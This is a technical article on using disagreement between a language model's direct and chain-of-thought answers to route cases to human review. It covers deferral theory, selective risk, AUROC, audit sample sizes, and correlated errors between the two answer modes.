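# Disagreement between a model's direct and reasoned answers as a trigger for human review

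## How the trigger works and what can count as a direct answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can give a direct answer straight away, or it can give a reasoned answer after writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. The disagreement trigger compares the same model's direct and reasoned answers to the same question and passes the case to a person if they differ in meaning. Passing the case to a person is called deferral.

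The rule is useful because models give wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Someone who runs a model on thousands of insurance claims or customer emails cannot read every reply and wants an easy way to pick out the ones that need reading.

A question went round social media in February 2026: should a person who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away? They should drive, since the car has to be there. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) changed the distance to 100 meters and put the question to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times with no further instructions. The model was wrong every time. When Jo's prompt made it set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, it was right in 85% of trials. Running both versions once would therefore probably produce one "walk" and one "drive". That disagreement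 would trigger human review, but it would not show which answer is right.

The contrast between direct and reasoned answers goes back to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). In their example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answers 27 when it responds directly and 9 when it first works through 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. They also had the model write its reasoning after the answer, which did about as well as giving no reasoning. An answer followed by an explanation therefore still counts as a direct answer.

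*Thinking with Nothinking Calibration* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes almost the same procedure as the one used here. The model produces a direct and a reasoned response in parallel, and a program extracts the final answer from each and compares them. If the answers match, the system returns the reasoned one. Otherwise, the model receives both answers and reasons a second time. The disagreement trigger sends these cases to a person instead.

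### Five outcomes and the measures built on them

Each case ends in one of five ways. The counts below are invented, for 100 cases.

| Outcome | Cases | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 70 | Answers |
| Only the reasoned answer right | 12 | Defers |
| Only the direct answer right | 4 | Defers |
| Both wrong, and different | 6 | Defers |
| Both wrong, and the same | 8 | Answers |

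The car wash and the apples belong in the second row. The third row is less intuitive but does occur. Wu and colleagues describe a shopper with $43 who wants to know the highest original price they can afford, given a 20% discount and a 7.5% sales tax. In reasoning mode, their model calculated 43 divided by 1.075 as about 39.95 instead of exactly 40, and answered $49.94. Its direct answer of $50 was correct. *BrainBench* (2026), which tested models on commonsense brainteasers, likewise found that extended reasoning brought only modest gains and made results worse in some categories.

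A reviewer who assumes that one of two differing answers must be right will be mistaken when both are wrong. This can be the most common kind of disagreement. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared direct answers to factual questions with answers to guided sub-questions. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1, both answers were wrong in 67% of the disagreements. The last row holds the shared wrong answers, which reach the user without review. The collision rate is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question are identical, which here is 8 out of 14.

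All the measures of the trigger come from these five cells, but most of them depend on which answer counts as the model's own.

| Measure | Meaning | Reasoned answer counts | Direct answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of cases the system answers without deferring | 78% | 78% |
| Selective risk | Error rate among the cases the system answers itself | 8/78 = 10% | 8/78 = 10% |
| Flag precision | Share of deferred cases in which the model's answer was wrong | 10/22 = 45% | 18/22 = 82% |
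| Flag recall | Share of all the model's errors that the system deferred | 10/18 = 56% | 18/26 = 69% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of correct answers that the system deferred | 12/82 = 15% | 4/74 = 5% |
| AUROC | Probability that the signal ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The first two rows stay the same whichever answer the user gets, because the two answers agree in meaning. The other rows change a lot. The 12 cases in which only the reasoned answer was right are false alarms if the system would have returned the reasoned answer, but catches if it would have returned the direct one. Wu and colleagues return the reasoned answer. Madhwal and colleagues judge the direct one, so a flag precision from their work does not apply to a product that shows users the reasoned answer.

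If the reasoned answer is the one that counts, the model is wrong in 18 of the 100 cases, so a reviewer picking cases at random would find an error 18% of the time. Reviewing only flagged cases raises that to 45%, the flag precision, though more than half of the flagged answers are still correct.

Wu and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 1,319 grade-school math problems. The direct and reasoned answers were both right in 1,069 cases, only the reasoned answer was right in 89, and only the direct answer was right in 56. Both were wrong in the remaining 105, where they differed in 54 cases and matched in 51. If the system returned the reasoned answer, the trigger would have sent 15% of the problems to human review, including 110 of the 161 that the reasoned answer got wrong.

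### Four ways to get a direct answer

The oldest way to get a direct answer is to prompt the model for the answer alone. Wei and colleagues showed the model a few worked questions with bare answers and let it imitate them. Madhwal and colleagues instructed the model to output one line containing only the final answer. Such prompts control only the visible reply, and many recent models reason in a hidden stage before it. Madhwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort throughout, including for its "direct" answers, so for that model they were comparing two kinds of reasoned answer.

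A hybrid model uses the same weights (the numbers learned in training) with or without written reasoning, which is turned on or off by a setting or a control word in the prompt. Some models don't allow reasoning to be turned off completely. Dartmouth's *How do I set the degree of "reasoning" when using REASONING models?*, a help page covering models of late 2025, lists "none" as an option for GPT-5.1 Thinking, but nothing below "low" for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 Instant sets its reasoning level automatically.

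Hybrid models often write out their reasoning even when thinking is switched off. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, an open hybrid model from Alibaba, on AIME24, a set of 30 competition math problems. With thinking on, it solved 63% and wrote about 11,400 tokens per problem. With thinking off, it solved 24% and still wrote about 4,100 tokens per problem, or several pages of text. The block reserved for reasoning was empty, but the visible answer contained reasoning, including an occasional "wait" where the model corrected itself. Using a second model as a judge, the researchers found this kind of reasoning in 92–100% of thinking-off outputs across three sizes of Qwen3 and three benchmarks.

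Wang and colleagues also trained models from a common base to find out why reasoning leaks into replies when thinking is off. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, a model trained only on direct solutions scored 53% and used 430 tokens on average, while a hybrid with its thinking off scored 77% and used nearly 3,000. More training data and a two-stage schedule (reasoning first, then both modes) made the thinking-off replies considerably shorter but did not separate the modes. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about released hybrid models and describes the off setting as "a softened form of thinking".

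The boundary between direct and reasoned answers can also shift after release. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examined hybrid models after further reinforcement learning in thinking-off mode only. Much of the accuracy gain came from thinking leaking into that mode rather than from better direct answers. Updating a model may therefore change how often the trigger fires, even if the prompts stay the same.

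The operator can also force the answer. The software opens the model's reasoning block, writes in it that thinking has finished, and closes it, so the model has to go on to its solution. Wu and colleagues did this with the DeepSeek models. The model can still reason step by step in the solution itself, as it did when it reached the correct answer of $50 in the shoe problem. The operator can also cut off a trace halfway and close the block in the same way, which gives the answer the model would have settled on at that point.

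*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a much stricter version. It appended "Final:" to the car-wash question and read off the probabilities the model gave to "walk" and "drive" as the next word, so the model could not write out any steps first. This method requires access to those probabilities, and the paper used seven models with openly available weights.

The remaining way changes how the reasoned answer is produced. It compares the answer to a plain direct prompt with the answer reached through a series of guided sub-questions. For example, the model might find the founding members of the European Union, then their capitals, then the northernmost of these. Jo's four-part framework is loosely similar. In both cases somebody has chosen the steps for the model, and this outside help can be fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated Jo's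 test on the later Claude Sonnet 4.6. The framework alone gave the right answer in 100 of 100 trials, but inside two longer prompts of the kind a product would use, accuracy was 0% and 30%. With the first of those prompts, the direct and reasoned answers would both have been "walk", so the case would not have been sent for review.

The choice among these methods affects how many cases the trigger defers. Suppose the reasoned answer is right in a share *a* of cases and the direct answer in a smaller share *b*. Then only the reasoned answer is right in at least *a* − *b* of cases, and the trigger defers all of those. For Qwen3-8B on AIME24, that is at least 39 problems in 100, and every one is a false alarm if the system returns the reasoned answer. Less accurate direct answers raise this minimum. In Wang and colleagues' training experiment on MATH500, where reasoned answers were 86% right,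 the minimum is 9 in 100 with the leaky hybrid's own direct answers, and it would be 33 in 100 with direct answers as weak as those of the model that had never learned to reason.

Leakage therefore saves reviewers some work, but it probably also weakens the check, because two answers that both come from written reasoning are more likely to share an error. A figure for the trigger is hard to interpret without knowing how the experimenters got the direct answer and how many tokens the model used to produce it.

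### Deciding whether two answers are the same

For math problems, a program can compare final answers character by character, or nearly so. Wu and colleagues did this and list it as a limitation, because free-text answers must be compared by meaning. Usually another language model makes this comparison, following written rules. The judge in Madhwal and colleagues' study treats two numbers as equal if they are within 5% (or within 0.5), requires dates to match exactly, and accepts a partial list as equivalent to a full one unless the question asks for a set number of items.

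Rules like these determine what the trigger can catch. Under the 5% tolerance, $49.94 and $50 count as the same answer, so the error in the shoe problem would go unreviewed, while exact matching would flag it. But on free text, exact matching would also flag "NYC" against "New York City", and reviewers would get too many such cases.

Judges make plain mistakes too. Li and colleagues had people check a model that was grading free-form replies to questions like the car-wash one, and the people agreed with it 89.7% of the time. In a second test, they gave a judge background notes that fitted one version of each question but not the edited version. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited version as wrong. With neutral notes, it made no mistakes in 480 replies. Those judges were grading answers against a key, which is slightly different from comparing two answers, but there is little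 reason to expect comparison to be safer. A judge that treats two different answers as the same can let an error through. One that treats matching answers as different causes a needless review. In the invented table, doing so in one in ten of the 70 both-right cases would add 7 needless reviews to the existing 22.

### Two routes, one set of weights

The trigger is meant to catch errors that appear in only one of the model's two answers. Wu and colleagues suppose that a direct answer relies on patterns recalled from training and tends to miss details, while reasoning involves exploration and checking but can continue past a correct answer. If the two modes fail for different reasons, they should rarely fail together.

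Their counts give some support for this. Over eight runs on MATH500 with the 7-billion-parameter model, the direct and reasoned answers agreed on 75% of problems, and 4.9% of those agreed answers were wrong. Two reasoned answers agreed on 90% of problems, and 5.8% of those agreed answers were wrong. The paper's own percentages are lower because they divide by all 500 problems instead of the agreed ones. Using the direct answer screened out some extra errors but left clearly fewer problems with an agreed answer. The comparison doesn't show which pairing would do better if both answered the same number of cases.

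A hybrid model's direct and reasoned answers come from the same parameters, as *Thinking Leakage* (2026) notes, so both can be wrong because the model never learned a fact or learned a false one. The model may also habitually misread a kind of question, and reasoning doesn't always correct this. When Li and colleagues forced an immediate answer to the car-wash question, six of their seven models preferred "walk" in every phrasing. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, show replies from Gemini and DeepSeek that give numbered reasons and still recommend walking. They also built 1,145 questions with a similar hidden catch, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, avoided the catch in only 24% of them. They selected questions that a strong reasoning model had already failed, so the rate in everyday use will be higher.

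## Theory of when a system should defer

The theory of deferral starts by comparing the cost of reviewing a case with the cost of acting on a wrong answer. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, which wear and noise can make ambiguous. Such a machine could refuse to read a character, and Chow looked for the rule that minimized the expected cost of its decisions.

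### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs $50 to put right, a review costs $10, and the reviewer always finds the right answer. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being wrong, acting on it costs $50 × *p* on average, so review is cheaper once *p* is above 20%. With *L* for the cost of an error and *R* for the cost of a review, Chow's rule is to defer when

*p* × *L* > *R*, or equivalently *p* > *R*/*L*.

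Papers usually set *L* to 1 and write *c* for the cost of a review, so the system answers only if its chance of being right is above 1 − *c*. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets *c* vary from case to case. A long contract takes more time to review than a short email, so the chance of error must be higher to justify reviewing it.

The rule doesn't require an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where it makes no difference whether the model's chance of being right is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8. This suits the disagreement trigger, which only sorts cases into two groups. In the invented table of 100 cases, if the reasoned answer is the one used, 45% of the flagged answers and 10% of the agreed answers are wrong. The best use of the trigger is therefore to review only the flagged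 cases when *R*/*L* is between 10% and 45%, every case when it is lower, and none when it is higher. For Wu and colleagues' grade-school math problems, the range is about 5% to 55%.

If each error costs $50 and each review costs $10, leaving all 100 invented cases to the model would cost $900, and reviewing all of them would cost $1,000. Reviewing only the 22 cases where the direct and reasoned answers disagree would cost $620, made up of $220 for the reviews and $400 for the 8 cases where both answers are the same and wrong. Reviewing 22 cases picked at random would cost about $920, slightly more than leaving every case to the model.

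Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An operator of the trigger might likewise set separate thresholds for different kinds of question, because a disagreement about arithmetic may not carry the same risk as one about a date.

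Sometimes nobody can sensibly quantify the harm of an error, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver (*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). The operator can then set a target instead. Chow also considered minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate, which suits a team with a fixed number of reviewing hours. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the reverse problem, in which the operator sets the highest acceptable selective risk and the system answers as many cases as it can within that limit.

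### When the reviewer can be wrong too

If the reviewer gets a case wrong with probability *q*, deferring it costs *R* + *q* × *L*. Deferral then pays only when

*p* − *q* > *R*/*L*.

At the prices above, the flagged cases in the invented table are worth reviewing only if the reviewer gets fewer than about 25% of them wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if review is free, the system should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. They note that a cost per query is easy to add.

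The reviewer's error rate here means their error rate on the flagged cases, which may be much higher than their average. If the two answers differ mainly on hard questions, people may find those questions hard too. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment and a doctor who is even worse at it. In that case, it may be better to let the model answer despite its uncertainty. This may also be better when the reviewer is biased against a group of people.

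Madras and colleagues call their approach learning to defer. They prove that the older reject option, which assigns a fixed penalty to every deferred case, is equivalent to learning to defer when the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case. Learning to defer replaces the fixed penalty with the reviewer's actual losses, so the system needs a record of what reviewers decided and whether they were right.

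Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the deferral rule together. In their toy example, an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the model can only draw a straight line between classes. A model trained on all the data fits neither group well. If the expert handles the larger group, the model can be fitted to the smaller one and do about as well as possible. Later work extended the method to several experts, but *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that many of the training objectives can fail to find a perfect combination of model and deferral rule even when one is available.

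The disagreement trigger does not change the model or account for who reviews the cases. An operator can partly compensate by logging the reviewers' results and turning the trigger off for types of cases where the reviewers do no better than the model.

### The risk-coverage curve

Most warning signals are scores with a threshold that the operator can adjust. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, plot coverage against selective risk to show what each setting achieves. Changing the threshold traces a curve on this plot.

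For a small example, take ten answers and rank them from least to most suspect. Suppose the fifth, eighth and tenth are wrong.

| Answers kept | Coverage | Last answer added | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 10–40% | Right | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | Wrong | 20% |
| 6 | 60% | Right | 17% |
| 7 | 70% | Right | 14% |
| 8 | 80% | Wrong | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | Right | 22% |
| 10 | 100% | Wrong | 30% |

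The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Here it is 0.128. A random order would average 0.30, and a perfect order, with the three wrong answers last, would give 0.065.

This area rises sharply when a confident answer is wrong. If the wrong answer in fifth place moves to first, the area jumps to 0.337, which is worse than a random order, even though the other two wrong answers are still near the bottom. This happens because the curve now starts with a single kept answer that is wrong, a selective risk of 100%. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this makes the area a poor summary. They divide the number of errors among the kept cases by the total number of cases instead of by the number kept. On that measure, the same move raises the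 area from 0.10 to 0.14, still better than the 0.165 of a random order. Their measure changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets. The choice of measure matters for language models because they can be confidently wrong.

*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's 1970 result that, on a plot of errors against deferrals, the slope at the best operating point equals the rejection threshold. The last case worth deferring is the one where the model's chance of being wrong is exactly *R*/*L*.

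The ROC curve, another common plot, shows flag recall against the false-alarm rate. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that when two models are equally accurate, one has the better ROC curve throughout exactly when it has the better risk-coverage curve throughout. The theorem therefore covers two signals applied to the same reasoned answers, but not a comparison between a signal applied to direct answers and one applied to reasoned answers, because direct and reasoned answers differ in accuracy.

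### A yes-or-no signal gives one point

The disagreement trigger has no adjustable threshold. In the invented table, adding the trigger lowers the model's coverage from 100% to 78% and its selective risk from 18% to 10%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, faced the same difficulty with language models trained to decline some questions, because each trained model has a fixed answer rate. They imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model makes fewer errors, but the second might match it by answering only its most confident 5%. So they adjust the threshold on a graded signal until the share of questions answered matches the fixed model's, and then compare error rates. A fair test of the trigger would likewise set the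 competing signal's threshold to defer 22% of cases.

An operator with too few reviewers can review a random half of the flagged cases, which moves the invented system to 89% coverage and 15% risk. Reviewing some agreed cases at random, in addition to all the flagged ones, lowers coverage but not risk, because 10% of the remaining agreed answers are still wrong. With a yes-or-no signal, selective risk can't fall below the error rate among agreed answers.

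El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that in one setting a learner can avoid all errors on the cases it answers by deferring on the others. Their learner considers every rule from a finite list that fits all the training examples, and defers when those rules give different answers for a new case. If the true rule is on the list, it is always among the rules compared, so any answer they all give must be right. No other strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more cases. The disagreement trigger similarly compares the model's direct and reasoned answers, but nothing ensures that either is right.

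Some software draws a full curve even for a yes-or-no signal. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found one implementation that treated answers with equal scores as separate steps, so the curve depended on the order the tied answers happened to be in. Another let the risk drop to zero beyond the last real point, which favors signals whose lowest coverage is high. The trigger has only two scores, so nearly all of its answers are tied, and an area computed in either of these ways is a poor measure of how well it works.

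AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is easier to work out. Pick one wrong and one right answer at random. Let *r* be the flag recall and *f* the false-alarm rate. The signal ranks the pair correctly if it flags only the wrong answer, which has probability *r*(1 − *f*). It ties if it flags both or neither, which has probability *rf* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*), and ties count half. Adding these up gives

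AUROC = *r*(1 − *f*) + ½[*rf* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)] = ½(*r* + 1 − *f*).

The AUROC of a yes-or-no signal is therefore the average of flag recall and one minus the false-alarm rate. For the invented reasoned answers, this average is (0.56 + 0.85)/2, or 0.70. Wu and colleagues' counts give a recall of 68% and a false-alarm rate of 8%, so the AUROC is 0.80.

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, warns that AUROC can mislead for a yes-or-no predictor, which has only one threshold, because AUROC summarizes performance across many. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, give a formula for the largest possible area under a ROC curve that passes through a given point. By that formula, a graded signal that exactly matches the invented trigger at 78% coverage could have an AUROC as high as 0.93, and a similar calculation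 shows it could be as low as 0.47. Comparing the trigger with graded signals by AUROC therefore doesn't settle which one to use at the coverage the operator wants.

AUROC also doesn't measure precision, as Chicco and Jurman point out. Suppose the trigger keeps its recall of 56% and false-alarm rate of 15%, but the model improves until only 2% of its answers are wrong instead of 18%. The AUROC is still 0.70, but precision falls from 45% to 7%, and reviewers spend most of their time confirming correct answers.

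### Turning disagreement into a score

The operator can turn the trigger into a graded signal by measuring how strongly the direct mode disagrees. One option is to look up the reasoned answer's probability under the direct mode, which Li and colleagues' method of reading the next-word probabilities after "Final:" would provide. Suppose the reasoned answer to two questions is "drive", the direct answer to both is "walk", and the direct mode gives "drive" a probability of 45% for one question and 2% for the other. The yes-or-no trigger would flag both cases equally, but the graded score would mark the 2% case as more suspect.

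The score also distinguishes among cases where the two modes agree. If the direct mode gave the shared answer a probability of only 55%, the operator can send that case to review too, and may get below the floor that limits the yes-or-no version. The method works best with short answers. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City", split its probability, so someone has to add their probabilities together.

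Where the probabilities aren't available, the operator can ask for the direct answer ten times and count how many replies differ in meaning from the reasoned one, which gives eleven possible scores. In Jo's car-wash test, a reasoned answer of "drive" would have differed from all twenty unprompted replies. If the direct answer differs from the reasoned one 20% of the time, ten samples will still show no disagreement in about one case in nine.

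*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) grades disagreement in a related way, using copies of a model saved during training. It also proves that recalibrating scores without changing their order leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. To improve the curve, the signal has to rank the cases differently. Recalibration can still provide the error probabilities that Chow's rule needs. For example, past cases might show that seven disagreements in ten mean a 35% chance of error.

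### From a labelled sample to a guarantee

An operator can't tell from a score and a threshold alone how many errors will get through. Geifman and El-Yaniv estimate this from a sample of cases with known answers. Their procedure sorts the sample by confidence, tries a threshold, and counts the errors among the answers kept. It then computes the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with that count. If this upper bound is below the target error rate, the procedure lowers the threshold to keep more answers; otherwise it raises the threshold. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they asked for at most 1% error with 99.9% confidence, using about 5,000 labelled images. On separate test images, the system answered 79% of cases and got 0.9% of those wrong.

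*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies the idea to language models. The method works with any uncertainty score, and the experiments used semantic entropy, which measures how widely ten sampled answers spread over different meanings. The paper compares the exact Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes from the binomial distribution, with the simpler and looser Hoeffding bound. For OpenChat-3.5 on trivia questions, with a target of 5% error, the exact bound gave a usable threshold in all 100 random splits of the data, while the Hoeffding bound gave none. With the exact bound, the system answered 67% of questions and got 3.9% of those wrong. For the weaker Vicuna-7B on commonsense questions, where 41% of all answers were wrong, neither bound gave a usable threshold for the 5% target.

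Their theorem requires a list of thresholds chosen in advance and divides the permitted chance of failure among them. Their implementation instead tries every score in the sample as a threshold and does not divide the chance of failure. This may matter in difficult cases. For Vicuna-13B on the commonsense questions, the implementation found a threshold for the 5% error target in 14 of 100 splits, and the average error in those splits was 5.5%. The yes-or-no trigger avoids the issue because it requires only one test, of the error rate when the direct and reasoned answers agree.

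The audit needed for that claim is simple to work out. Suppose the operator wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of agreed answers are wrong. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen agreed cases would be 0.99 to the power *n*. This has to be 5% or less, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

or 299 error-free cases. An audit planned to tolerate one error needs 473 cases, and one planned to tolerate two needs 628. The operator has to choose the size beforehand, because extending an audit after an error turns up gives a bad system extra chances to pass. With the Hoeffding bound, even an error-free audit would need almost 15,000 cases.

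The audit adds work because it covers agreed cases that nobody would otherwise check. At 78% coverage, the operator needs about 380 incoming cases to collect 299 agreed ones. If the auditors notice only 80% of the errors, an audit that finds none supports an upper limit of 1.25% on the error rate instead of 1%.

A system like the one in the invented table would fail at once, because we would expect about 30 errors among 299 agreed cases. In Wu and colleagues' study, direct and reasoned answers agreed on 1,120 problems, and 51 of those answers were wrong. That result would support a claim that the error rate is under 6% when the two answers agree, for problems of the same kind.

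### When the mix of cases changes

The calculation assumes that future cases come from the same source as the audited ones. Dong and Shinnou also require the model and its sampling settings to stay fixed, so an update to the model calls for a new audit.

A change in the mix of cases alone can break the guarantee. Suppose that when an insurer's model gives matching direct and reasoned answers, those answers are wrong for 0.3% of routine claims and 6% of unusual ones. If 95% of the cases with matching answers are routine, the overall error rate is about 0.6%, and an audit may well support a guarantee that it is below 1%. After a storm, unusual claims rise to 30% of these cases. The error rate is now about 2%, although the rate for each kind of claim is unchanged. The share of cases flagged for review may not change enough for anyone to notice.

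Auditing each kind of claim separately protects against this change, since a limit that holds for both kinds holds for any mixture of them. Reaching 95% confidence that both limits hold takes about 370 clean cases of each kind. In this example, the unusual claims would fail the audit, and the insurer would have to review them all or accept a higher limit. Separate audits don't help with a kind of claim that wasn't in the sample.

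### Whether disagreement is informative

These methods give valid results with any signal, even a useless one. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume nothing about the quality of the confidence score. If a coin toss decided which of the invented cases to defer, the remaining answers would still be wrong 18% of the time. With a large enough audit, the methods would correctly reject a 10% error target and certify a 25% one, but sending half the cases to review would not have lowered the error rate among the rest.

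Rabanser divides the gap between a real system and an ideal one into five sources: noise in the cases, the limits of the model, ranking errors, small samples, and a remainder that includes changes in the data. Adding a disagreement signal doesn't change the model's answers, so it can reduce only the ranking errors. The theory can't give the size of that reduction, which depends on how often the direct and reasoned answers contain the same mistake.

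Zhang and colleagues' analysis shows exactly which number is missing. If the signal leaves the answers unchanged, then for an overall error rate *e*, coverage *c* and flag precision *v*,

selective risk = (*e* − (1 − *c*)*v*) / *c*.

With an 18% error rate and 22% of cases deferred, a useless signal has a flag precision (the share of flagged cases that are errors) of 18%, and the risk (the error rate among the remaining cases) stays at 18%. A perfect signal has a flag precision of 82% and reduces the risk to zero. The hypothetical trigger has a flag precision of 45%, which reduces the risk to about 10%. Where a real trigger falls between 18% and 82% has to be measured on labelled cases.

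## Theory of what agreement between two answers can show

The disagreement trigger misses an error only when the direct and reasoned answers are both wrong and also the same. Let *b* be the chance that both are wrong, and let *s* be the collision rate, the chance that the two wrong answers then coincide. The share of all cases that get through as errors is

missed errors = *b* × *s*.

If the answer the system returns is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the trigger catches all of those errors except the missed ones, so

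flag recall = 1 − *bs*/*e*.

For the reasoned answers in the invented table, this is 1 − 8/18, or 56%, as before.

The format of the question can matter as much as the model's accuracy. Suppose the reasoned answer is wrong in 20% of cases, the direct answer in 30%, and both in 12%. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong answers always match (*s* = 1). The trigger then misses errors in 12% of cases, and its recall is only 40%. If the question asks for an amount of money, two wrong answers might match one time in ten (*s* = 0.1). The trigger would then miss errors in 1.2% of cases, for a recall of 94%. An insurer may therefore catch more errors by asking its model how much a claim is worth instead of whether it is payable, provided that the wrong amounts vary.

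Multiple-choice questions fall in between. With three wrong options and random errors, *s* would be one third and recall would be 80%. But errors are rarely random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' wrong answers matched more often than random errors would, and in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At that rate, recall in the example would be 48%.

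A single tempting wrong option is enough to raise *s*. If a model, when wrong, picks one of three options with probabilities 80%, 10% and 10%, two independent wrong answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore corrects its agreement rates for how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models. Because *s* is an average over the cases where both answers are wrong, questions with a tempting wrong option count for more in it than their share of the workload.

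### Why both answers fail together

If the two answers failed independently and the direct answer had error rate *d*, *b* would be *e* × *d*, which in the example is 20% × 30%, or 6%. Recall on yes-or-no questions would then be 1 − *d*, or 70%, because the direct answer would be right as often on the questions the reasoned answer got wrong as on the rest. Real models do worse. In Wu and colleagues' grade-school math test, both answers would have been wrong on about 24 problems if the errors were independent, given the two error rates, but both were wrong on 105.

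Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out why independence fails. Their subject was software that runs several separately written programs and takes a majority vote. For each input *x*, they define θ(*x*) as the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, that is

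average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the rate of joint failure that independence predicts. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the programs fail together more often than that, even if the programmers work separately.

Their illustration uses two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability ½ × 0.16 + ½ × 0.36 = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 we would expect if they were independent.

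The excess of joint failures can be much larger when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, no programmer's program fails on about 99% of inputs, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programmers' programs to fail. A single program fails about twice in 10,000 runs. Their figures imply that two programs would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Under independence, a majority vote among five programs would make failures more than 100,000 times rarer, but in this case it makes them only about 100 times rarer.

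A model's direct and reasoned modes need not find the same questions hard. Each mode has its own failure rate on each question, and the formula becomes

*b* = *e* × *d* + covariance of the two failure rates.

The covariance is positive if questions that are hard for one mode tend to be hard for the other. Suppose both modes always answer the easy half of the questions correctly. On the hard half, the reasoned answer is wrong 40% of the time and the direct answer 60%, independently of each other. The overall error rates are again 20% and 30%, but both answers are wrong in ½ × 40% × 60% = 12% of cases. The product of the overall error rates accounts for 6 percentage points of this, and the covariance for the other 6. On yes-or-no questions, the covariance lowers recall from 70% to 40%.

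The covariance can also be negative. If the direct mode made mistakes only on questions that the reasoned mode always got right, *b* would be zero and the trigger would catch every wrong reasoned answer. If the two modes fail for different reasons, as Wu and colleagues suppose, the covariance would be lower, but in their counts it is still well above zero.

Two separate calls to a model use separate random draws, so one reply cannot influence the other. The replies are statistically dependent only because they share the model's weights and the question, which may be hard for this particular model. Asking again with a new random seed doesn't remove that dependence. If the operator gets the direct answer by cutting off the same reasoning trace, the two answers also share the text written up to that point, which can make them agree more often.

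### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Engineers already relied on disagreement between programs in the 1980s. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, and if their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Some engineers also proposed testing software by running two versions on many inputs and treating every matching output as correct, so that they wouldn't have to work out the right answers.

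*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no values, and a single wrong value counted as a failure.

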